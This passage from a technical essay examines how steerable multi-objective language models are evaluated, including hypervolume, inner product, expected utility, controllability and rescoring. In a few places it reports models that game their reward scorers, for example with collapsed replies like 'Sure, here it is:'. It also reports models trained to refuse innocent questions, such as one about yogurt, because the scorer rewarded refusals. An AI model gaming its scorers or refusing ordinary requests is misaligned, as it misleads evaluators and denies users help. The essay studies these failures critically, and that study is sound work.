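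The figure of 3.02 is probably too low for helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues scored responses from a model before training it for either objective, and found a rank correlation of about −0.65 between the two scores. If the noise in the means follows the same pattern, a setting whose helpfulness score is too high by chance tends to have a harmlessness score that is too low. Random points then scatter along the direction of the trade-off, where they are less likely to dominate one another. With a perfect negative correlation, all eleven points would be non-dominated.

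Fronts that arise by chance matter most when the objectives barely conflict. For one pair of summarization scorers, Lee and colleagues found that their model gave nearly identical responses at every weight, and that even models trained separately for each weight spread out only slightly. On such a task, differences between the methods' fronts could easily be noise.

A shuffling test gives a chance baseline that accounts for these correlations. The evaluator randomly reassigns each prompt's eleven responses among the eleven settings, keeping each response's scores together, then recalculates the means and the indicator. Repeating this a thousand times shows which values the indicator would take if the weights had no effect. The test needs no new responses and works for hypervolume as well as counts.

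### What papers report

Lee and colleagues reported a mean and standard deviation over five seeds for every indicator, which few papers on steerable models do. Xie and colleagues plotted three seeds for long answers but reported single values in their tables. Zhong and colleagues plotted three seeds for one experiment and gave no error estimates in their main table.

In Lee and colleagues' table, the standard deviation of the hypervolume ranges from 1% to 11% of the mean across five methods and three pairs of objectives. A lead of a few percent from a single run could therefore disappear in the next one. One example is Panacea's 1% lead over Rewarded Soups when Zhong and colleagues scored both by accuracy, since Panacea's hypervolume varied by 2% to 4% between seeds in Lee and colleagues' tests.

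Five seeds are enough to separate some results but not others. On harmlessness and helpfulness, Lee and colleagues' method scored 10.59 and Bone Soups scored 9.48, a lead of about ten standard errors. On summarization, the lead was 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.14.

A seed can control the training run, the sampling of responses or both, and papers should state which. Varying only the sampling takes little compute but misses training runs that go badly. Repeated training doesn't replace a large test set, because every run may use the same test prompts and so share the same error.

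### Fairer comparisons

The simplest remedy is to use equal sweeps. When a baseline has only five trained models, the evaluator can run the steerable model at the same five weights. LambdaMix's sweep already includes three of its specialists' weights, so matching them would require running only two more settings, 0.25 and 0.75, with no training. The full sweep is still worth reporting separately, since steerable models have the advantage of offering more settings without more training. Equal sweeps can still be too short, as the reversal between A and B shows, so it helps to report whether the ranking changes with a longer sweep.

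When the weights of two sweeps don't match, the evaluator can subsample the longer sweep by repeatedly picking as many settings as the shorter one has and averaging the hypervolumes. Every subset should include both ends of the longer sweep, because dropping them narrows the front. For A's five settings, the three subsets of three that keep both ends score 31, 37 and 31, an average of 33. This is lower than the 37 that A scores at B's weights, so matching the weights is better where possible.

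Bootstrapping over prompts estimates how much a result depends on the test set. The evaluator randomly draws prompts from the original list, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original. The evaluator then recalculates every model's points at every setting using the new list, and records the difference in hypervolume between two models. Repeating this several thousand times gives a confidence interval for the difference without generating new responses. Both models need the same list because the same prompts tend to be difficult for both. The interval doesn't cover variation in training, and it doesn't remove the bonus for clustered settings, since the resampled points are noisy too.

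Using separate data to select and score settings addresses that bonus. The evaluator uses half of the prompts to decide which settings are on the front and in what order. The other half supplies the scores for the two-objective formula, and the order stays fixed. For the model stuck at (6, 6), the result averages 36 however many settings the sweep has, because the noise in the second half is independent of the noise in the first. However, each half has fewer prompts, so its scores are noisier.

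The same separation should apply to choices made before the final test. Lee and colleagues tuned two baselines on data kept apart from the scoring data. Xie and colleagues chose Bone Soup's main parameter from short training runs. The chosen value had the highest final hypervolume on only one of the three objective pairs for long answers, so their main result is not simply the best of several attempts. They also tuned a second parameter, which pushes the merged model further from its starting point. Lee and colleagues found that the released code tunes this second parameter on data that overlaps with the training set, and left that step out of their own comparison.

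## Whether the model follows the weights

Hypervolume, spacing and coverage depend only on which points a model reaches, not on the weights that produced each point. Suppose a programming error swaps A's end points. A user who asks only for helpfulness now gets the most cautious responses, at (1, 9), and a user who asks only for harmlessness gets (9, 1). The set of points is unchanged, so A's hypervolume stays at 37 and its spacing at 0.66, although the control now works backwards.

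### The inner product

The inner product is the simplest indicator that uses the weights. The evaluator multiplies each mean score by its weight, adds up the results to get a weighted score for each setting, and averages over the sweep $W$:

$$IP = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W}\sum_k w_k\, s_k(w).$$

A's weighted scores are 9 at the harmlessness-only setting, 5.5 at equal weights and 9 at the helpfulness-only setting, so its inner product is 7.83. After the swap, the two end settings each score 1 and the inner product falls to 2.5. B's inner product is 6.67.

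A high inner product doesn't prove that a model follows its weights, because better scores at every setting also raise it. An identity from statistics separates the two effects:

$$IP = \sum_k \bar{w}_k\, \bar{s}_k + \sum_k \mathrm{cov}(w_k, s_k).$$

Here $\bar{w}_k$ and $\bar{s}_k$ are the averages of a weight and its score over the sweep. The covariance is positive if the score tends to be above its average when the weight is above its average. The first sum gives the model's general level, and the second gives the benefit of responding to the weights. The last row of the table shows a model that can't be steered and scores (6.8, 6.8) at every setting.

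| Model | Hypervolume | Level | Response to weights | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 5.17 | 2.67 | 7.83 |
| A with its ends swapped | 37 | 5.17 | −2.67 | 2.50 |
| B | 44 | 5.67 | 1.00 | 6.67 |
| Fixed at (6.8, 6.8) | 46.2 | 6.80 | 0 | 6.80 |

The fixed model beats B on both hypervolume and inner product. It would be a reasonable choice for many users, but a researcher would be wrong to take its inner product as evidence of control. Publishing the two sums separately would prevent this mistake and requires only the mean scores the evaluator already has. Both sums still depend on the units of each objective.

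### Expected utility

A low inner product can mean that a model has no good points or that it gives them to the wrong users. Expected utility helps to tell these apart. Hayes and colleagues credit it to Zintgraf and colleagues, who proposed it in 2015 for reinforcement learning. It assumes that each user sees all of a model's points and picks the best one. Felten, Gareev and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the version for users who value a weighted sum of the scores:

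$$EU = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{p \in S}\, w \cdot p\Big].$$

The average runs over the weights that users might have. If these are the weights in the sweep, expected utility cannot be lower than the inner product, because the point the model assigns to a user is one of the points the user could have picked. The difference is the average utility that users lose because the model does not follow their weights. Swapped A has an expected utility of 7.83, the same as before the swap, and an inner product of 2.5, so the loss is 5.33. For the original A and for B, the loss is zero.

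The measured harm from misreading is also zero for the model fixed at (6.8, 6.8), since its users have no better point to switch to. This measure therefore doesn't show how much control a user has.

Noise can make expected utility exceed the inner product even when the true gap is zero, because picking the best of several noisy points favours lucky ones. Hypervolume is biased in the same way. If a model has the same true scores at all eleven settings and each mean has an independent standard error of 0.25, its expected utility will exceed its inner product by about 0.33 on average. In both cases, using separate prompts to choose settings and to score them removes most of the bias.

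Hayes and colleagues note that expected utility requires a good estimate of what users want. The ranking of A and B, for example, depends on which weights users choose. B is better for users whose helpfulness weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, and A is better for everyone else. If all weights are equally common, A has the higher expected utility, 7.03 to 6.33. If users only choose helpfulness weights between 0.3 and 0.7, B does, 6.01 to 5.88. Developers of a deployed model could estimate the distribution of weights from the settings people choose, provided that users understand the control.

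Zintgraf and colleagues also proposed maximal utility loss, which needs no such distribution. It is the most that any user could lose by choosing from one model's points instead of from the best possible set. Researchers can use the pooled points of all compared methods in place of that set, though a new method may change the pool. The maximal loss is 0.56 for A, at a helpfulness weight of 5/9, and 2 for B, at either end of the weight range.

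### Points that no linear user would choose

Hayes and colleagues object that hypervolume rewards points that are worthless to users with linear preferences, who value a weighted sum of the scores. Suppose A's middle point were (4.5, 4.5) instead of (5, 6). Without a middle point, A's hypervolume from (0, 0) would be 17, and adding (4.5, 4.5) would raise it by 72%, to 29.25. But expected utility would stay the same, because the new point's weighted score is 4.5 for any weights, while the better of the two end points always scores at least 5, so no user with linear preferences would choose the new point.

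Where a front bends inwards, a point lies below the straight line between two others. If users' preferences are linear, none of them would choose that point, but hypervolume can still favour a model for having it.

The usual reply is that real preferences may not be linear. Hayes and colleagues themselves argue that a weighted sum can't express every human preference, and that many people may find it unacceptable to add ethical considerations to economic ones. For example, a company might require a score of at least 4 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Only (4.5, 4.5) of the three points would then be usable, and its contribution to hypervolume would be justified.

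Random mixing complicates this reply, because a developer could answer each prompt with one of A's two end settings, chosen by coin toss. The mean scores would be (5, 5), which dominates (4.5, 4.5). Lee and colleagues note that weighted sums can reach the whole front if policies can be mixed this way, although they call this an idealization for a single model. The mixture's mean scores would satisfy the company, but half of its responses would be very cautious and half very permissive. A company that cares about individual responses would still prefer (4.5, 4.5).

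The case for linear preferences is stronger for steerable models than for most other systems, because users state their preferences as weights. But someone who chooses equal weights may just want both qualities to be acceptable, and may not be willing to trade a point of one for a point of the other. The training objective can also differ from the weighted sum. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that because their method, LambdaMix, standardizes the rewards, it need not optimize any fixed weighted sum of the raw scores. The inner product therefore measures LambdaMix against a somewhat different goal from the one it was trained for.

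Even when preferences are linear, hypervolume and expected utility can grow at very different rates. Hayes and colleagues tracked both while training a controller for a dam that had to supply water and avoid floods. In one round of training, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30%. In Huang and colleagues' robot experiments, by contrast, hypervolume grew much faster than expected utility. Percentage gains depend on where each scale starts, so these results don't give a general rate for converting one measure into the other.

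### High hypervolume with almost no control

The clearest example from language models is an ablation (a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes) by Karouzos and Aletras. During training, LambdaMix uses the preference weights to set both the mixture of adapters that generates the responses and how much each reward counts in the update. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B with one or both of these fixed at equal weights, then tested every version on helpfulness and harmlessness at the usual eleven adapter mixtures.

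| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights (LambdaMix) | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The version trained entirely at equal weights has a hypervolume of 0.8203, compared with 0.7760 for the best baseline. Yet moving the control from one end to the other changes its scores by less than 0.2. The full method's hypervolume is only 6% higher, but its scores change more than ten times as much. Varying the weights in training is therefore responsible for nearly all of the control, though a reader who saw only the hypervolumes would probably think it a minor refinement.

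The distant reference point, at raw scores of (−9, −9), helps explain the small gap, because a single good compromise dominates most of the measured area. The same paper includes two methods that each train one fixed policy and accept no weights. On this task and base model, their hypervolumes were 0.732 and 0.724, higher than those of three (0.691 to 0.710) of the four baselines that take weights.

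The pattern did not hold on every task. When Karouzos and Aletras repeated the ablation on rewriting comments to hide personal details, both versions that varied only one component had a hypervolume of 0.324, below the untrained base model's 0.342. Poor control and low hypervolume can therefore occur together, but hypervolume can't show whether the control works.

The inner product would not have been a reliable check either. LambdaMix's inner product on helpfulness and harmlessness, computed on the converted scores, was 0.910. Given how far its scores moved, at most 0.03 of this can come from the model's response to the weights, and the rest comes from how high its scores were overall. If the model had responded to the weights in reverse, its inner product would still have been at least 0.85, higher than those of the same three weight-taking baselines, which were between 0.830 and 0.842.

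### A better score with less reliable control

Xie and colleagues found a less extreme conflict when they summarized Reddit posts with Llama 2 7B. They scored the summaries on faithfulness to the post and on a prediction of which summary people would prefer. Controllability is again the share of pairs of settings in which every score moves in the same direction as its weight.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Controllability | Settings on the front |
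|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.23 | 2.03 | 0.82 | 6 of 11 |
| Bone Soup | 1.12 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 11 of 11 |
| MOD | 0.62 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 11 of 11 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.61 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 11 of 11 |

Rewards-in-Context has the highest hypervolume, but only six of its eleven settings are on its front. Its controllability of 0.82 means that in about ten of the 55 pairs of settings, at least one score moved the wrong way. Xie and colleagues described the method's control as poor.

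Rewards-in-Context also has the highest inner product, so users with linear preferences would on average get better summaries from it than from Bone Soup, despite its faulty control. It might be a reasonable choice for someone who sets the weights once, but adjusting them after reading a summary could make the next one worse on the quality the user had asked for more of.

Low controllability may not be due entirely to the model. Rewards-in-Context takes target scores in its prompt, so someone has to convert the user's weights into targets first. A poor conversion would lower controllability even if the model hit every target. Rerunning the same model with a different conversion would help locate the problem.

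Bone Soup also converts the user's weights before merging models, and Xie and colleagues tested the method without this step. With two objectives, the method can train one model on a reward that is 60% factuality and 40% relevance, and another on the reverse. If these models were merged directly in the user's proportions, a user who asked only for factuality would get the first model, which was also trained for relevance. Bone Soup therefore solves for the proportions that match the request. Here, it takes three times the first model's parameters and subtracts twice the second's.

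When Xie and colleagues skipped this step on long answers, the fronts were worse than Bone Soup's on all three pairs of objectives and worse than Rewarded Soups' on one of them. This kind of misreading narrows the range of requests, so it can remove good points from the front and lower the hypervolume. A misreading that only rearranges the same points, as in swapped A, leaves the hypervolume unchanged.

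### When the two indicators give opposite rankings

On their summarization task, Lee and colleagues found that the method with the lowest hypervolume had the highest inner product. The objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. The last two columns show the lowest weighted score across the sweep and the gap between the highest and lowest scores. All values are averages over five seeds.

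| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Lowest weighted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' method | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 |

Panacea's worst-served user fares worse than any other method's. But its best-served user gets a weighted score of 2.52 (the sum of the last two columns), compared with 2.07 for Bone Soups and 1.87 for the new method. The inner product is an average, so very good results at some weights can make up for poor results at others.

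A and B differ in the same way. A has the lower hypervolume measured from (0, 0), the higher inner product, the lower worst score (5.5 against B's 6) and the wider gap (3.5 against 1). Both rankings are valid. The inner product favours the model that does best on average at the weights in the sweep, while hypervolume, with a reference point as close as (0, 0), favours the model with better compromises.

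Panacea's lead over Bone Soups on inner product is about two standard errors, so it may not be real. Its last place on hypervolume is much more certain, since it scores about ten standard errors below Rewarded Soups. The task is also an unusual test of control because the two objectives barely conflict. Before training, the rank correlation between their scores was about −0.19, compared with −0.65 for harmlessness and helpfulness. Because there is so little to trade off, differences in inner product may mostly reflect overall score level.

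On Lee and colleagues' other two pairs of objectives, hypervolume and inner product ranked the methods identically, except that the bottom two swapped places on harmlessness and helpfulness. Opposite rankings are therefore possible but not typical, at least in this study.

### Companion measures

Papers on steerable models add several simpler measures, and each gives a misleading result for at least one of the models below.

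| Measure | A | A with its ends swapped | B | Fixed at (6.8, 6.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span of each objective | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Reversals | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Controllability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest weighted score | 5.5 | 1 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Gap between weighted scores | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |

**Span** measures how far the scores move but not in which direction, so swapped A has the same span as the original. In Karouzos and Aletras's tests on Qwen3-4B, the expert-routing baseline HoE had a helpfulness span of 1.04, wider than LambdaMix's 0.79. But nine of HoE's twenty steps in the sweep (ten for each of the two objectives) went the wrong way.

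**Reversals** count those wrong-way steps. Their main weakness is that a score that never changes also has no reversals. In the rewriting experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, the baseline PRISM had no reversals on hiding personal details because its score was the same at all eleven settings.

With noisy scores, a model that ignores its weights should have about five reversals in ten steps, since each step is equally likely to go up or down. Three of the weight-taking baselines on Qwen3.5-9B had between four and seven reversals on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, about what chance would produce. The prompt-reading baseline had three on helpfulness and two on harmlessness, and LambdaMix had one and zero. If the errors at different settings were independent, chance alone would give three or fewer reversals about 6% of the time and two or fewer about 0.4% of the time.

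Reversals are also measured on mean scores, and individual prompts can behave differently. In an example from Karouzos and Aletras, LambdaMix answered a question about manipulative marketing techniques. Its harmlessness score fell from 10.6 at the harmlessness-only setting, where it declined to describe the techniques, to 5.8 at equal weights. The score then rose to 7.8 at the helpfulness-only setting, even though harmlessness had no weight there. The model's mean harmlessness score across all 1,354 test prompts had no reversals.

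**Controllability** compares every pair of settings, so unlike the reversal count, it also detects the fixed model. But it ignores the size of each change, so a model whose scores moved by a thousandth of a point in the right direction at every step would get a perfect 1.00. Rewarded Soups got 1.00 on Xie and colleagues' summarization task, although its hypervolume was half that of Rewards-in-Context.

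With three or more objectives, the formula can also understate how well a model follows its weights. If two settings give an objective the same weight, the pair counts only if that objective's scores are exactly equal, which almost never happens with real scores. On the 66-setting grid for three objectives, 31% of pairs give one objective the same weight, so even a model that followed its weights perfectly would typically score no more than 0.69. Comparing only the objectives whose weights differ between the two settings would fix this.

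**The lowest weighted score** depends on a single setting, and a model can do well on it by ignoring its weights. The model fixed at (6.8, 6.8) beats both A and B on this measure. Lee and colleagues reported it together with the gap, which should be smaller when a model serves different preferences more evenly. They warned that a small gap can also mean that the model ignores its weights. A model that ignores its weights can also have a large gap, such as 7 for a model fixed at (2, 9). For this reason, they interpreted the gap alongside the lowest weighted score and the plotted front.

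## What the scores stand for

Every indicator is computed from mean scores, whether or not it also uses the weights. Choosing a better indicator can't recover differences between individual responses that averaging removes, or correct the scorer's errors.

### Compromises that exist only on average

Suppose a developer turns the coin toss between A's two end settings into a control by weighting the coin. With probability $q$ the system answers at the helpfulness-only setting, and otherwise it answers at the harmlessness-only setting. Its mean scores are $(1 + 8q,\; 9 - 8q)$. If the evaluator tests $n$ evenly spaced values of $q$ from 0 to 1, the hypervolume from (0, 0) is

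$$HV = 49 - \frac{32}{n-1}.$$

Eleven values give a score of 45.8, which beats B's 44. The two end settings alone score 17, so the coin adds 28.8 without producing any new responses. If every response scores exactly its setting's mean, each one is at (1, 9) or (9, 1).

Part of the lead over B comes from the longer sweep, since the coin-flip system scores only 33 with three values of $q$. But with 34 or more values it passes 48, the most that B could reach with a finer sweep. The measures of control don't reveal the problem either. Both mean scores move the right way at every step, so the system has no reversals and perfect controllability, and its span is 8 on each objective. Coverage, however, favors B, because B dominates five of the eleven mixed points and the mixture dominates none of B's. Expected utility also doesn't reward the coin flip, because for a user with linear preferences a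 mixture is never better than the better of its two ends.

Hypervolume rewards the mixture because it multiplies averages. If $h$ and $m$ are the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of individual responses, measured from the reference point, then

$$\bar{h}\,\bar{m} = \overline{hm} - \mathrm{cov}(h, m).$$

The left side is the area of the mean point's box, and $\overline{hm}$ is the average area of the boxes that the responses would have individually. For a fair coin, the mean point (5, 5) has a box of area 25, while each response has a box of area 9, and the covariance of −16 accounts for the difference.

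Real helpfulness and harmlessness scores also tend to move in opposite directions, but the effect on hypervolume is usually much smaller than in the coin example. With a mean of (6, 6), a standard deviation of 2 on each score and a correlation of −0.65, as in the tests by Lee and colleagues, the mean point's box has an area of 36, while the boxes of individual responses have an average area of 33.4.

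A language model can behave like the coin without any deliberate randomness. If raising the harmlessness weight makes it refuse a larger share of prompts but leaves its other answers unchanged, the mean scores trace a smooth curve. Users may want this behavior if the model refuses the dangerous requests and answers the rest, but it is much less useful if the refusals are arbitrary.

The share of responses that meet a minimum score on both objectives helps distinguish these cases. With a minimum of 4, B's share is 100% at all three settings and the coin-flip system's is 0% at all eleven, again assuming responses score their setting's mean. Someone has to choose the minimums, but the calculation otherwise uses only the individual scores the evaluator already has.

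Mean scores alone can leave it very uncertain how many responses are both correct and fully compliant. Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix on Qwen3.6-27B, using mathematics problems with two formatting instructions each. With all the weight on accuracy, 95.3% of answers were correct and the model followed 74.5% of the instructions. The share of responses that were correct and followed both instructions could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 74.5%. With all the weight on instructions, accuracy was 47.0% and compliance was 97.8%, so the share was between 43% and 47%. The accuracy-only setting is probably better for someone who needs both, but the published means don't prove it because the two ranges overlap.

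### Single prompts and groups of users

The means also don't show that the control works differently on some prompts. On the question about manipulative marketing, LambdaMix's helpfulness score rose from 5.7 at equal weights to 8.0 at the helpfulness-only setting, and its harmlessness score also rose, from 5.8 to 7.8. By these scores, the helpfulness-only answer dominates the equal-weights answer.

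The content of the answers suggests why. At equal weights, the model described false scarcity, including fake countdown timers, and warned that they are deceptive. At the helpfulness-only setting, it opened with a remark about transparency and described showing a high "original price" beside a discount. The scorer may have rated one technique as more harmful than the other. Such chance differences largely cancel out in the mean, but they can still affect a user who asks only one question.

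An evaluator can look for this by computing a front for each prompt and averaging the hypervolumes. With one response per setting, each prompt's front for the coin-flip system contains only (1, 9) and (9, 1), so its average hypervolume is 17, while B's is still 44. If the evaluator first averaged the scores of many responses to each prompt, the coin-flip system's hypervolume would return to 45.8. Single responses are noisy, and noise inflates hypervolume, so these values are safer for comparing models with similar variation between responses than for estimating quality.

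Fronts for groups of users are less noisy and can still show who benefits. Yang and colleagues grouped users by which objectives had the largest weighted losses before training and reported hypervolume for each group. APO had the highest or joint-highest value in 22 of 24 combinations of group, dataset and base model. The table shows two of the eight groups from the UltraFeedback dataset with Qwen, and the average over all eight.

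| User group | APO: hypervolume | FedAvg: hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| C6 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| C7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average of eight groups | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The average suggests a clear improvement over FedAvg, but users in group C7 saw none on this measure. No method did well for them, and the other five methods scored only between 0.07 and 0.09. Comparing APO's 0.17 with its 0.40 is less informative because the groups have different preferences and test prompts. Each group had only five test users with 50 evaluation examples each, so small differences within a group could be chance.

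A group average can hide differences within the group, just as an overall average can. Grouping prompts by type of request would also make sense for an objective such as harmlessness, because a model that is safe on average may be unsafe on one type of request.

### What the scorer rewards

An axis label can misdescribe what the score measures. Lee and colleagues measured humour with a classifier that they say favours brief, casual replies over long explanations, and their prompt told the model that humour meant being brief and casual. Their helpfulness scorer rewards thorough, detailed answers. A front between these two scores may therefore mostly show a trade-off between short and long answers, and a model could do well on it without being funny.

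Scorers can also give high marks to broken text. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each weighting on a small set of high-scoring examples. They compared this method with five others on the helpfulness and harmlessness of an assistant based on Llama 2 7B. They also counted collapsed responses, which either repeated a short phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. One of the five other methods, MODPO, trains a model for each weighting directly on pairs of responses.

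The last column below shows roughly what would happen if collapsed responses scored zero on both objectives. It assumes that they currently score as well as the others, that they are equally common at every setting, and that hypervolume is measured from zero on both objectives. If a share c of responses collapsed, each mean is then multiplied by 1 − c and the hypervolume by (1 − c)².

| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses | Hypervolume with collapsed responses at zero |
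|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 7% | 0.65 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.633 | 42% | 0.21 |
| MODPO | 0.507 | 14% | 0.38 |
| MORLHF | 0.378 | 35% | 0.16 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.361 | 31% | 0.17 |
| MOD | 0.355 | 50% | 0.09 |

Rewards-in-Context has the second-highest hypervolume, although two-fifths of its responses are collapsed. With the penalty, it falls well behind MODPO, even though MODPO ran at only five weights and Rewards-in-Context at eleven. The test for collapse is crude, because a good long answer can repeat a phrase four times, and even the untrained base model had a collapse rate of 19%. Still, the hypervolumes alone would not reveal a problem. Gu and colleagues give "Sure, here it is:" as an example of a collapsed response, which is useless but contains little that a harmlessness scorer would penalize.

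### Checking with a different scorer

Most of these studies train and evaluate with the same reward models. Training pushes a language model towards responses that score well, including ones the reward models overrate, so some of the gain may disappear when a different scorer rates the same responses. New test prompts don't solve this, since the reward models can make the same mistakes on them.

Lee and colleagues tested for the problem by rescoring every method's existing responses with a previously unused reward model for each objective, so any change came from the scorers. Their own method still had the outermost front on both datasets, BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. On BeaverTails, Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods under the original scorers,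 at 6.60 against 10.59 for the leader, so the new scorers widened an existing gap there. The rescored results are plots without hypervolumes, so it is unclear how much of the leader's margin remained.

Lee and colleagues attributed the collapse to the target scores in Rewards-in-Context's training prompts, from which the model learns to reproduce what particular reward models score highly. The reinforcement learning methods also optimize reward model scores directly, but a penalty for drifting from the starting model may have limited how far they could exploit those scores.

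The rescoring also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness scorer for HH-RLHF. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, the trained models refused even innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original scorer rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalized them, so the high-harmlessness half of every method's front got worse on both objectives. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is appropriate.

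Correcting such a fault may barely change hypervolume. Suppose A's harmlessness score of 9 at its most cautious setting includes 2 points earned by needless refusals, and a new scorer lowers that setting from (1, 9) to (1, 7). A's hypervolume from (0, 0) falls only from 37 to 35. But B's (4, 7) now dominates that setting, so B's coverage of A doubles from one-third to two-thirds, and A loses its advantage for users who want only harmlessness. The rescored points are therefore worth publishing along with the rescored indicator.

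Yang and colleagues trained on labelled pairs of responses and scored the results with ArmoRM, a reward model they had not used in training. Rewards-in-Context also did badly in this study, averaging below the untrained base model in three of the four experiments. That fits the findings of Lee and colleagues, but each user had only 20 examples, and too little data could explain the result equally well.

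Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge long answers with different trade-offs between factuality and relevance. GPT-4 favoured Bone Soup over Rewarded Soups across the weights they tried, as did the reward models. A language model judge is a useful check because its errors probably differ from those of a small reward model, but it has its own biases, such as a tendency to prefer longer answers. Xie and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

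Whether a second scorer is needed depends on the objective. A model has little room to exploit a score that checks a mathematics answer against the known solution. But some rule-based scores are easier to exploit. Lu and colleagues' clarity score, for example, checked for words such as "first" and "second", which a model can add without explaining anything better.

Karouzos and Aletras's rewriting task is at greater risk, because Qwen3-8B scored how well the model hid personal details both in training and in the final test. The model could have learned wording that misleads Qwen3-8B but not another reader. Karouzos and Aletras caution that the scores don't establish protection against someone who tries to infer the details.

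Rescoring takes little work if researchers save the models' responses, since nothing needs retraining or regenerating. Ideally, the new scorer should use different human judgements as well as a different base model. Two scorers trained on the same labels can share the same faults, which makes their agreement weak evidence. When the old and new scorers disagree, someone has to read the responses, as the yogurt example shows, because the new scorer could be wrong.

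### Choosing settings by hypervolume

Researchers often use an indicator to choose how to train a model and then report the same indicator as the result. Bone Soup's main parameter, $\beta$, is the share of the main objective in each specialist's training reward. Xie and colleagues trained with values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for 20% of the steps and measured hypervolume on a small validation set. For long answers, 0.6 gave the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives, so they used it for the main comparison. They also published the final hypervolumes for the values they had rejected.

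| Objectives | Bone Soup, β = 0.6 | Bone Soup, β = 0.7 | Bone Soup, β = 0.8 | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, relevance | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Completeness, relevance | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Factuality, completeness | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The choice of $\beta$ did little harm here, since even the worst value beats Rewarded Soups on every pair, although its lead on completeness and relevance is only 1%. Xie and colleagues wrote that 0.6 was also the best value after full training on factuality and completeness, but the hypervolume in their table is slightly higher at 0.8.

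The result would be more doubtful if they had picked the winner from the final test scores. Suppose several candidates are equally good and their measured hypervolumes differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the best of three will exceed the true value by 0.85 standard deviations, and the best of ten by 1.54. With a standard deviation of 5%, well within the range that Lee and colleagues found between training runs, that is a spurious gain of about 4% or 8% over an equally good baseline with only one attempt.

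Selecting models by hypervolume is harmless when the final test uses fresh prompts, the baselines get comparable tuning, and either the final score comes from a new training run or the lead is too large to be luck. Testing on separate data is essential when there are many candidates or their scores are close, which includes choosing among checkpoints from one training run. It is also essential for methods that train on hypervolume itself.

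The results of Yang and colleagues show why the number of attempts needs reporting. On UltraFeedback with Llama, their main table gives APO an average preference-weighted score of 0.79, against 0.74 for the best baseline. In a later test of how to group users, APO has a "best" score of 0.79 and an average of 0.72. Their settings list five starting checkpoints for this dataset. If "best" means the best of several checkpoints, the 0.05 lead is a fair comparison only if the baselines had as many checkpoints to choose from.

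Comparable tuning also means retuning for each task. When Lee and colleagues tested their version of Bone Soups on the assistant task, its front collapsed at $\beta = 0.6$, the value that had worked for long answers, so they used 0.7. Keeping 0.6 would have made the baseline look much worse than it is. They also trained this baseline and their own method at three learning rates, and their own method produced a better front at each one. Because they show all three results, readers don't have to trust their choice of a single learning rate.

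Fresh prompts can't remove the influence of the indicator or the scorer. If A and B were two candidate versions of one method, the reference point would determine which one the developer kept. Choosing among many candidates with one reward model also favours those it scores too highly by mistake, even if nobody trained on its scores. A final check with a different reward model would help detect this, provided the developer doesn't then use the result to choose again.
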